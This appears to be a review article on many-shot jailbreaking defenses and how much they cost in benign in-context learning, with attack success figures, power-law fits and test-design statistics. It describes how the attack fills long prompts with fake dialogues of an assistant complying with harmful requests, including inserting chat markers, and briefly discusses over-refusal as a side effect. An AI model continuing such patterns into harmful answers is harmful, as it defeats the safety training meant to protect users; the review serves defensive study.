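# What defenses against many-shot jailbreaking cost in benign in-context learning

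## Many-shot jailbreaking, its defenses and what counts as a cost

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text they receive before answering. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern by complying with a request that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Researchers have proposed several defenses, but people also rely on learning from examples for ordinary work, so a defense that stops the model from copying harmful examples might make it worse at copying useful ones. Any such loss is a separate question from how well the defense blocks attacks.

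### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with translation. A prompt might list "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" and end with "milk:". The model will probably write "lait" without being asked to translate. It learned French in training, and the two pairs only show which task the user wants. When a task is less familiar, the model relies more on the examples, since they may be the only place where the rule appears.

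Each question with its answer is one shot. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes in-context learning formally. Given k pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k), the model behaves as if it had learned a function that maps each x to its y, and it applies that function to a new x. More shots usually improve performance, at least up to a point. A plot of performance on a harmless task against the number of shots is a benign learning curve, and most of the evidence on how much defenses impair benign in-context learning concerns whether that curve changes.

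Many-shot jailbreaking became practical when models began to accept long prompts. In 2023 the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to as many as ten million in some models. In 2024 Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested prompts containing up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Safety training still worked when the prompt had only a few examples, but on requests about deception, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer 0.39% of the time after one example, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205.

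Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The examples in the attack make compliance the most likely continuation, just as the pairs in the translation prompt make a French word the most likely continuation. But the attack's examples must also overcome a trained tendency to refuse.

### Negative log-likelihood and the power law

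The obvious way to score an attack is its success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. This is a blunt instrument when the rate sits near zero, because an attack can be getting steadily closer to working while the count of successes stays at nothing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They fixed a particular answer in advance, read off the probability that the model gave it, and took the negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.9 has an NLL of about 0.1, one with probability 0.5 has 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Lower means more likely. Averaged over many choices of examples and final questions, the quantity is

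NLL(n) = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

where the q's and a's are the n example questions and answers, q\* is the final question and a\* the answer under test. In an attack, a\* is a harmful answer and the defender wants its NLL high. On a benign task, a\* is the correct answer and the user wants its NLL low.

NLL is only a proxy for what a model will write, because it measures the probability of one specific wording. A model can assign that wording a low probability and still be likely to produce a different answer that is just as harmful or, on a benign task, just as correct.

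As the number of shots rises, NLL tends to fall along a regular curve. Anil and colleagues describe it with a power law:

expected NLL = C n^(−α) + K, for n shots.

C sets the starting height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast NLL falls as shots accumulate. K is the level that NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, a straight line on log-log axes. Researchers therefore call log C the intercept and α the slope, ignoring the minus sign.

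The formula has no finite value at n = 0, and C + K is strictly the NLL at one shot, but Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples. In an appendix, they offer a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, with an extra fitted constant n_c. This variant is finite at zero shots and often fits better at small n.

Changing C and changing α have very different consequences for a defender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is zero and an attack starts to work once NLL drops to 0.5. The attack then needs (C/0.5)^(1/α) shots, which is 64 when C = 4 and α = 0.5. Doubling C to 8 raises the requirement to 256, so the attack still works but needs a prompt four times as long. Halving α to 0.25 while leaving C at 4 raises it to 4,096. If α falls to zero, further examples add nothing, so no prompt is long enough. Raising K above 0.5 would also stop the attack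 at any prompt length, and Anil and colleagues name this as the other acceptable outcome.

Delaying the attack still has some value. The required number of shots grows exponentially with the intercept, so a large enough increase could put the attack beyond a given product's context window. Anil and colleagues grant this, but point out that an attacker can combine many-shot prompting with another jailbreak that lowers the intercept again. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether training can change the slope as well as the intercept.

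*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives a related description, based on probability, of models that accept images as well as text. It treats a model as having some odds of being in a harmful mode rather than a safe one. Safety training sets the starting odds heavily in favour of safe behaviour, and each harmful example then adds a roughly constant amount to the logarithm of the odds of harmful behaviour. A defense can worsen the attacker's starting odds, which resembles raising C, or reduce the evidence each example carries, which resembles lowering α. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a curve of this family to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Instruction tuning had lowered the starting probability of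 harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to bring back with examples.

Arora and colleagues fitted the power law and three other formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average normalised errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. C, α and K are therefore a convenient summary of a measured curve, but the power law's good fit does not establish what is going on inside the model.

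### The kinds of defense

Targeted fine-tuning trains the model further on many-shot attacks paired with safe answers, so that it learns not to continue the pattern. Because this changes the model's weights, it could change the response to any prompt, including harmless ones.

In input sanitization, the operator removes special markers from the user's text before the model receives it. Chat models use these markers to tell the user's turns from the assistant's, and an attacker with sufficient access can insert them to make invented dialogue look like real history. Once they are removed, the attacker has to use improvised labels instead. Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitization and targeted fine-tuning separately and as a combined defense.

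Other defenses add text to the prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* introduced the In-Context Defense, which supplies examples of refusals. Anil and colleagues tried placing a warning before and after the user's text. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a single fixed refusal example after the final question.

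A defense can also change a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. The usual method, activation steering, adds a vector chosen to push the model towards some behaviour. Ackerman and Panickssery tried many versions of activation steering and abandoned it because each was either too weak to affect the attack or strong enough to disturb normal in-context processing too.

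Finally, an operator can limit the length of the prompt. Anthropic calls this the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but would rather let users keep long inputs. The loss of benign in-context learning has to be measured for the other defenses, but here it can be estimated with little or no experiment. If the limit leaves room for 16 examples and a task keeps improving up to 64, users lose the improvement between 16 and 64.

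### Defining learning cost

Let A(k) be a model's accuracy on a harmless task when the prompt holds k shots. The gain from examples is A(k) − A(0). The learning cost of a defense at k shots is the gain of the undefended model minus the gain of the same model with the defense in place:

learning cost = [A(k) − A(0)] undefended − [A(k) − A(0)] defended.

Suppose a model sorts customer messages into categories under a company's labelling scheme. Without a defense, it scores 40% with no examples and 80% with 64. With a defense, it still scores 40% with no examples, but only 60% with 64. The gain from examples falls from 40 points to 20, so the learning cost is 20 points. A test without examples would show no difference between the two models. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented numbers.

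| Model | Accuracy, 0 shots | Accuracy, 64 shots | Gain | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40% | 80% | 40 points | |
| Defended, learns less from examples | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Defended, weaker throughout | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 0 points |
| Defended, better before any examples | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 20 points |

In the third row, the defense harms the model, but the model gains as much from the examples as before, so the loss is one of general capability. The last row shows a problem with the definition. There, the additional training happened to cover the task, so the model starts with higher accuracy and has less left to gain. The formula gives the same 20 points as in the second row, although a user who supplies 64 examples is no worse off. Reports of a learning cost should therefore include the zero-shot accuracies, so that readers can tell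 whether the model has stopped learning from examples or just had less to learn.

The measure is also noisy because it combines the sampling errors of four accuracies. With 200 independent test questions per accuracy and scores near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each accuracy and about 7 points for the learning cost. A measured learning cost of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces this noise. The same subtraction works with NLL if the sign is reversed, because learning a benign task lowers NLL.

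Three other side effects of defenses are easy to mistake for a loss of in-context learning. One is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers usually test for it with single questions that merely sound dangerous, so a model can pass even if it has lost some of its ability to learn from 64 examples. But if a defended model starts to refuse whenever it meets a long list of question-answer pairs, its accuracy at 64 shots will drop, and the formula will include that drop even if the model could have worked out the task. Reading the wrong answers would show whether they were refusals or mistakes.

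General capability loss is a decline in what the model could already do, such as solving school mathematics problems. Poorer reading of long documents is a separate problem, since a model may find a fact deep in a long report and still fail to infer a rule from dozens of short examples. Chen and colleagues rightly measured over-refusal, general capability and long-document performance on separate benchmarks, but they did not plot a benign learning curve. Ackerman and Panickssery tested over-refusal, conversation and a task that a model can only solve by learning from its examples.

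### Why a cost is plausible

The main reason to expect defenses against many-shot jailbreaking to impair benign in-context learning is that the attack and in-context learning may rely on the same circuits (parts of the network). Anil and colleagues suggest that if they do, it may be difficult to protect a model against the attack without harming its general ability to learn in context. They did not show that the circuits are the same.

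They found some evidence for this. On six datasets unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Winogrande (commonsense puzzles), NLL fell with added shots along power laws like those for the attack. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to need fewer harmful examples, as one would expect if the attack relies on an ability that grows with model size. But the benign curves came from the base model for Claude 2.0, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, so they do not compare harmless and harmful learning in the same finished model.

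Anil and colleagues also described a simplified model that would produce such a law. In it, a single attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier in the prompt, averages one vector from each shot. As the number of shots n grows, the average approaches its expected value, with random deviations that shrink as 1/√n. Averaging over prompts cancels these deviations to first order and leaves a term proportional to 1/n, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the examples are harmful, so it would apply equally to benign ones such as "cheese: fromage". Anil and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether real models work this way.

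However, similar curves are weak evidence for shared circuits, particularly when several formulas fit the data about equally well. Even if the circuits are shared, a defense would not necessarily impair benign in-context learning. The model could still extract patterns from its prompt as before, and the defense could act afterwards, on whether the model carries out a pattern it has identified as harmful. In the terms used by Zhang and colleagues, a defense might reduce the evidence that examples supply for harmful behaviour without reducing the evidence that distinguishes one harmless task from another. Only measuring a benign learning curve with and without the defense can settle whether existing defenses are that selective.

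## Which benign tasks can reveal a loss

A benign task can reveal a loss of in-context learning only if the undefended model does better with examples than without them. Suppose a model answers 85% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, both with no examples and with 400. A defense could destroy the model's ability to learn from examples without changing that score, so an unchanged score would not be evidence that the ability survived. In studies of undefended models, scores on several well-known benchmarks stay roughly flat as examples are added, while scores on other tasks keep improving over hundreds of examples.

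### Benchmarks with little to gain

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, wanted to replace long lists of examples with a short written summary. They needed tasks on which long lists helped, so they compared 8 examples with hundreds on standard reasoning benchmarks. With 400 examples instead of 8, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) fell from 86.3% to 82.3% on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and moved from 94.5% to 95.1% on GSM8K (school word problems). With 250 examples instead of 8, its accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) moved from 57.1% to 56.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they used for their main experiments, did not improve on these benchmarks either.

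When the researchers read GPT-4.1's answers, they found that it broke the required answer format more often with many examples than with few. They blame part of the decline on these errors and suggest that the longer input distracted the model from the format. A model can therefore score lower with a long prompt even if its mathematics is sound. Someone who tested only a defended model at 400 shots might easily mistake such errors for an effect of the defense.

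The fall on MATH500 is weak evidence that examples do harm, because the test had only 100 questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores on a test that size is about 5 points. The GSM8K result is firmer because that test had 500 questions. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, so any gain from the extra examples must be small. But the GSM8K examples came from MATH500, and examples from GSM8K itself might have helped more.

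Honda and colleagues think these benchmarks test general academic knowledge, which strong models already have from training, so a few examples are enough to bring it out. They consider BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, more suitable because its tasks depend more on patterns within each dataset. For example, the model must identify the shape that a line of drawing code produces, or the type of error in a translation. On eight of these tasks, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 87.1% at 8 shots to 91.0% at 100 or 150. But Honda and colleagues had picked the eight because a first run showed a gain of more than one point, so the average may overstate how much the examples help. Even if it doesn't, a defense that removed the entire gain would lower the average by only about 4 points.

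### Tasks that keep improving

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues drew attention to the subject with *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a wide range of tasks. Later researchers say it found strong gains from hundreds of examples, including in translation into languages with little training data, but that performance sometimes peaked before the longest prompt. That version of Gemini has since been withdrawn, and when Honda and colleagues tried its successor on academic benchmarks, they did not find the gains they had expected.

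Classification tasks with many labels gain the most from additional examples. In the Banking-77 dataset, the model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as a failed top-up or a stolen card. Ten examples can illustrate at most ten of these categories. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested five classification datasets on a version of Llama 2 7B that could read 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised average accuracy across the five datasets by 36.8 points, and the paper reports gains of up to 50.8 points.

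Stronger models have less to gain from examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from a dataset with 151 labels, and accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off. At least some of the rise came from learning which labels existed, since the models produced fewer invalid labels with more examples. A test of whether a defense impairs learning should therefore list the permitted labels in every prompt, including the one with no examples, so that the gain doesn't include learning which labels exist.

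Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, compared more kinds of task. As prompts grew, classification improved steadily and summarization improved slowly, but translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. To see how models used the examples, they removed either the 10% most similar to the question or the 10% least similar. Removing the most similar hurt classification far more, which suggests that the model finds a close match and reuses its label. On five tasks that rely on such matches, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 32.1 points with 1,000-token prompts to 70.6 with 64,000-token prompts. On eleven tasks that require drawing on the examples as a whole, its score rose from 37.3 to 39.1.

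The steepest learning curves thus mostly measure the ability to find and reuse a similar example. If a defense left that ability intact but made the model worse at working out a rule from many examples, a classification test would miss the damage.

Algorithmic tasks test rule-finding more directly. In *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025), the model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden computer function and has to predict the output for a new input. A simple function, such as adding two numbers, needs only a few examples, so Yan and colleagues selected 300 functions for which they predicted extra examples would help most. GPT-4o scored 51.8% on these at 16 shots and 56.7% at 256. They tested 15 models with 4 to 2,048 shots, and improvement often stopped by 256.

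They also ran a control that would help in testing defenses, repeating 16 examples to lengthen the prompt without adding information. Most models did better with new examples than with repeats, so the gain came from what the examples contained. If a defended model does worse than the undefended one only when the examples are new, it has probably lost some ability to learn. If it also does worse with repeats, the defense may be reacting to any long list. Reading the answers can also help explain a low score. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was undefended, scored surprisingly low because it often mistook the final input for incomplete data and refused to answer.

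Whether examples improve performance on a task also depends on the model. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics problems with worked solutions. Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, rose from 66.2% on geometry at 16 shots to 73.1% at 128. With that reasoning switched off, it scored only 65.8% at 128. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such mode, sometimes got worse with more solutions. A published curve for one model therefore doesn't guarantee that another model, or even the same model with different settings, will gain from the same examples.

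More examples can improve translation when the model knows little of the language. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English into ten languages scarce in training data, including Efik and Quechua. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation. Going from 10 to 1,000 shots raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 2.0 to 18.1 points, depending on the language. Scores for translation into English rose much less, so the direction of translation matters when choosing a test.

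Adding more examples can lower performance. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested Javanese and Sundanese on two models that accept a million tokens. Gains levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples. Performance dropped in the second half of the context window, sometimes below the score with no examples. A comparison made only at the maximum length would therefore start from an undefended model that was already failing.

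Even so, the benign test has to be as long as the attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking grows more effective as shots are added, so a defense has the most to counteract in long prompts, and an 8-shot test could miss a side effect that appears only there. The number of shots doesn't fully determine a prompt's length. Honda and colleagues note that 1,000 examples from one language dataset take about 45,000 tokens, while 150 from BIG-Bench Hard take about 70,000. A benign test should therefore match the attack in both shots and tokens.

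### Recognizing a task and learning one

A model's performance can improve with more examples even if it learns nothing new from them. In the translation prompt that begins "cheese: fromage", the examples only show that the task is to translate into French, which the model can already do. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from the examples.

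Changing the labels separates recognition from learning. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. To test recognition, researchers assign these labels to the example reviews at random. A model that still sorts a new review correctly must be drawing on what it knew before, since the examples no longer contain the right answers. To test learning, they replace the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out from the examples what each symbol means. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses both tests. Models can have associations even with arbitrary symbols, so it is safer to vary which symbol stands for which label. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found, for example, that models tend to associate "0" with negative.

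A defended model might lose task recognition but keep task learning, or the reverse. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to separate attention heads, which makes selective damage plausible. Many-shot jailbreaking looks closer to recognition, since the model usually has the harmful knowledge already and the examples show it that the pattern is to comply. A defense could therefore weaken recognition more than learning. Tests with new mappings give the clearest evidence about learning from the prompt, but they would not rule out a loss in everyday uses where examples mainly show the model which of its skills to apply.

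Several recent benchmarks create new mappings by replacing category names with numbers. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) does this for three datasets of questions and user requests, where only the examples show which number belongs to which category. The parity task in Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning experiment also requires the model to learn from its examples. *MMLongBench* (2025) labels photographs with numbers and gives about ten examples per class. But it uses 5 classes in its shortest prompts and 50 in its longest, so the chance of a correct guess falls from 20% to 2% as the prompt grows. Its scores at different lengths therefore don't form a learning curve, though researchers could still compare a defended and an undefended model at any one length.

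Fine-tuning can spoil a test if the training data cover the task. In an example unrelated to jailbreaking, Lu and colleagues measured how well Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, translated English into Efik before and after they trained it on 1,012 sentence pairs.

| Gemma 3 27B, English to Efik | No examples | 250 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.8 | 29.3 | 9.5 |
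| After fine-tuning | 27.3 | 30.1 | 2.8 |

By the formula for learning cost, the training removed 6.7 points of gain, but the trained model translated better at every number of examples tested. Its lead was 7.5 points with no examples and less than 1 point from 25 examples onwards. The training had already covered the task, and the examples in the prompt came from the same pool as the training data. Prior training on a task can therefore be mistaken for a loss of learning from the prompt. It could also hide a real loss if a study reports only the score at 250 examples. Keeping the task out of the defense's training data avoids both problems.

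### How many questions a test needs

Even a suitable task reveals little if the test has too few questions. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Bertsch and colleagues took 250 questions from each dataset. At 80% accuracy, that number gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the score.

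Suppose a defense lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. A study might aim for an 80% chance of detecting this loss (its power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The true loss then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the power. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

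n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the loss. Using the variance at 80% for both models gives 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 6,300 questions each. Using 78% for the defended model raises this to about 6,500. With only 250 questions each, the smallest loss that the study could reliably detect would be about 10 points.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Some questions are hard for both models and others are easy for both, and comparing scores question by question cancels this shared variation. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed halves to about 3,150. Scores from a model before and after light fine-tuning may be more strongly correlated than that.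 If the defense turned 4 in every 100 answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, about 1,200 questions would be enough to detect the net loss of 2 points.

The size of the original gain matters even more. The table shows how many questions each model would need to answer for a study to detect the loss of half the gain, assuming independent samples and the same power and threshold.

| Task | Gain from added shots | Source | Questions per model |
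|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, five datasets | 36.8 points (10 to 1,000 shots) | Bertsch and colleagues | fewer than 100 |
| Geometry with worked solutions | 6.9 points (16 to 128) | Chung and colleagues | about 2,700 |
| Eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 3.9 points (8 to 100 or 150) | Honda and colleagues | about 3,700 |
| Hidden functions | 4.9 points (16 to 256) | Yan and colleagues | about 6,500 |
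| GSM8K | 0.6 points (8 to 400) | Honda and colleagues | about 84,000 |

The hidden functions need more questions than the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, even though their gain is larger, because accuracy varies most from sample to sample when it is near 50%. These figures compare the models at a single shot count. Measuring the full loss in learning also requires subtracting each model's score without examples, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed if all the samples are independent.

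A model can give different answers to the same question, which adds to the noise from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this added noise is usually the larger of the two. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. Where the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token instead, which removes it entirely.

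The examples in the prompt also add noise, since one set of 64 may happen to be more helpful than another. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this noise if every question follows the same 64 examples. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, the order of the examples mattered more as their number grew. It is therefore best to repeat the test with several sets and orders of examples, using the same ones for both models.

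Finally, failing to detect a loss does not show that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible. Suppose they choose 2 points and then measure a loss of 0.5, with a confidence interval from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 2.5. The loss would not be statistically significant, but the researchers could not claim that the defense was harmless, because the interval includes losses of more than 2 points.

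### A checklist for claims of no loss

Before accepting that a defense leaves benign in-context learning intact, a reader can check five things:

- The undefended model's score rises with the number of shots, on the same model and with the same settings as in the test of the defense.
- The score has room to fall. With many shots it should be well above both the score without examples and the score from guessing, a point to check on hard long-document benchmarks such as LongBench v2 and Loong.
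- The task is absent from the defense's training data, and the study gives the scores of both models without examples, so that any accidental overlap has a chance of showing up.
- The benign prompts contain as many shots as the attacks and are about as long in tokens.
- The study reports the uncertainty of the difference between the models, and states how large a loss it could have missed.

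## Likelihood curves before and after training against the attack

Anil and colleagues measured benign learning curves at several points while they trained models to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Early in training, benign examples in the prompt made a benign answer more likely, but after enough training they had no effect. The flat curve could mean that the model had lost some in-context learning, or that it had already learned everything the examples could show it.

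### Training data and tests

Anil and colleagues wanted a model that resisted the attack but could still process long prompts, so they trained it on harmless prompts as well as attacks. Each prompt contained 1 to 10 example question-answer pairs followed by a final question. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be benign or harmful, which gives eight combinations. They trained the model to give a benign final answer in all eight.

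The tests covered four of these combinations, with prompts lengthened to as many as 30 shots. The likelihood of a harmful final answer was measured in two of them, and the likelihood of a benign one in the other two.

| Example questions | Example answers | Final question | Final answer in training | Final answer in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | Benign | Harmful | Benign | |
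| Benign | Harmful | Benign | Benign | Harmful |
| Benign | Harmful | Harmful | Benign | |
| Harmful | Benign | Benign | Benign | |
| Harmful | Benign | Harmful | Benign | Benign |
| Harmful | Harmful | Benign | Benign | |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Benign | Harmful |

The pairs with benign answers came from two human preference datasets, one about helpfulness and one about avoiding harm. A model without safety training wrote the harmful answers, including those to harmless questions. Both benign tests repeat a combination from the training set and use the same kinds of data, so they measure learning on a task the model had already been trained on.

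The NLL values are large because Anil and colleagues summed the NLL of every token in an answer. An answer of 250 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a total NLL of about 250. Their plots for benign answers to benign questions use a scale from roughly 240 to 300. They could trace a whole curve with little compute, since a single pass through a 30-shot prompt gives the likelihood of each answer given everything before it.

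### Harmful answers after training

Anil and colleagues first trained the model on about a billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce given answers. The intercept for harmful answers rose, so an attack with few examples became less likely to succeed. The slope hardly changed, so a long enough prompt would probably still overcome the training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. The April 2024 version of the paper identifies the smaller model as Claude Instant. In the usual mix of training prompts, they replaced those that teach harmlessness with attacks of up to 10 shots. When an attack worked, the scoring model penalised the harmful answer. After 200 steps, the intercept was higher and the slope was unchanged, much as with supervised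 fine-tuning. Devoting up to half of the prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference.

Neither form of training changed the slope, so neither stopped the model from learning harmful behaviour from examples. These experiments therefore cannot show how much a defense that did stop it would impair benign in-context learning. A defense might leave benign learning intact just because it has little effect on in-context learning of any kind.

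The unchanged slope is also evidence that training did not destroy the models' general ability to respond to examples, since they still picked up harmful patterns from their prompts. If the benign curve went flat because the models lost some ability, the loss must have been more selective.

### Why the benign curve went flat

With enough supervised fine-tuning, the slope for benign answers converged to zero. Anil and colleagues explain that the network had learned the distribution of benign answers and so no longer benefited from benign examples.

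This explanation is plausible because the benign pairs were largely unrelated to one another. An answer about buying a guitar contains no facts that would help with a question about Cantonese opera, but it can show how long the answers are, what tone they take and whether the assistant is trying to help. Learning those things from the prompt is closer to task recognition than to learning a new task. Once training has made that kind of answer the model's default, another 30 examples of it add little.

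The power law shows how this could flatten a curve. When NLL = C n^(−α) + K, the slope on log-log axes, ignoring the minus sign, is

slope at n shots = α × (NLL − K) / NLL.

The fraction is the share of the NLL that further examples could still remove. It equals 1 only when K is zero. In long free-form answers K is probably large, because the model can't predict a writer's exact words however many examples it sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is 240, C is 20 and α is 0.3. The slope at one shot is then 0.3 × 20/260, or about 0.023. If training teaches the model most of what it would have learned from the examples, C might fall to 2. The slope would then drop to about 0.0025, even though α, the rate at which the model uses examples, has not changed.

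A simpler example, again with invented numbers and with K = 0, shows why the level of the curve matters as well as its slope. In this example, the NLL of a benign answer before training is 2n^(−0.3). The table compares this curve with two flat curves that training might produce.

| Model | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 32 shots | NLL at 256 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
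| After training, flat at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After training, flat at 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the trained model's curve is flat at an NLL of 0.6, the model gives the answer a probability of 55% at every length. The original model gave it 14% at 1 shot and 49% at 32, so a user with 32 examples or fewer loses nothing on this task. If the curve is flat at 1.5, the trained model does better than the original at 1 or 2 shots, but worse from 3 shots onwards and much worse at 32. In both cases the drop in NLL between 1 and 32 shots shrinks from 1.29 to zero, so the formula for learning cost gives the same figure.

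Anil and colleagues' account of supervised fine-tuning is consistent with a curve that is flat at a low level. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, where the benign intercept rose. But both flat curves in the table start below 2, so an intercept that doesn't rise is compatible with either. The important comparison is between the trained model's flat line and the lowest point the untrained model reached with many examples.

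Even the favourable case may not hold at the lengths that matter for this attack. If the original curve in the table kept following its power law, it would reach 0.6 at about 55 shots. Beyond that, the untrained model would assign the benign answer a higher probability than the trained model would. Anil and colleagues' test ended at 30 shots, so it could not have detected such a loss, and their longest attacks had hundreds of shots.

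### Could the model have learned to ignore examples?

The harmless explanation can be made more precise with the Bayesian account of in-context learning that Arora and colleagues use, in which a prompt's examples shift the odds between patterns the model has already learned. Suppose it has learned two ways of answering, one that gives the benign answer a probability of 55% and another that gives it 10%. If the benign pattern has a prior probability of only 10%, the benign answer has a probability of about 15% with no examples, 27% with one, 45% with two and 55% with four. Now suppose training raises the pattern's prior probability to 99%. The benign answer then has a probability of about 55% with any number of examples. Each example still multiplies the odds in favour of the benign pattern by 5.5, but the curve is flat because the pattern's probability was already close to 100%.

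Arora and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works this way on small models of up to 114 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on sequences of symbols from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on one source and fitted the Bayesian formula to their learning curves. Light fine-tuning strongly changed the prior probabilities of the sources but not the models' knowledge of each one. With more fine-tuning, the models also began to lose knowledge of the other four. So if the curve is flat after light training, learning may well be intact, but that is harder to assume after heavy training. It is not obvious whether a billion tokens of targeted fine-tuning would count as light or heavy for a much larger model.

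More worryingly, the training data may have taught the model to pay less attention to examples in general. The final answer was benign in all eight combinations, so the model could do well in training without distinguishing benign example answers from harmful ones. A defender wants the model to ignore that difference, but only that difference. If the examples also seldom helped with the final question in other ways, training gave the model little incentive to use them at all.

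Something like this can happen with a different kind of training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on labelled examples placed in their prompts, a method for adapting a model to a new domain. It covered four open models and eight test sets in translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal commands. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from having closely related examples in their prompts. Training with similar examples caused other problems, including a tendency to copy labels. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both kinds of problem.

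Anil and colleagues shuffled unrelated pairs to build their test prompts. If they did the same for training, their data resembled the random examples in *Contrast Matters*, at least in this respect. The analogy is loose, because the models in that paper were learning translation and similar tasks rather than safe behaviour. The harmful curves also kept their slope, so the model was still learning from harmful examples and had not learned to ignore all examples. It may still have lost part of its ability to learn from examples, for instance by making less use of their detailed content while still responding to their general character. Neither of the benign tests could distinguish a model with this partial loss from one that had nothing left to learn.

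### Rising benign NLL under reinforcement learning

The change in the benign curve after reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. Anil and colleagues report that the curve's slope also converged to zero, but its level rose, so benign answers from the test data became less likely than before training.

They think the cause was probably a mismatch between the model's new style and the test answers. Their reinforcement learning included general examples of helpful behaviour as well as attacks, and it may have moved the model towards that style. NLL scores one particular wording, so the model's own answers need not have become worse.

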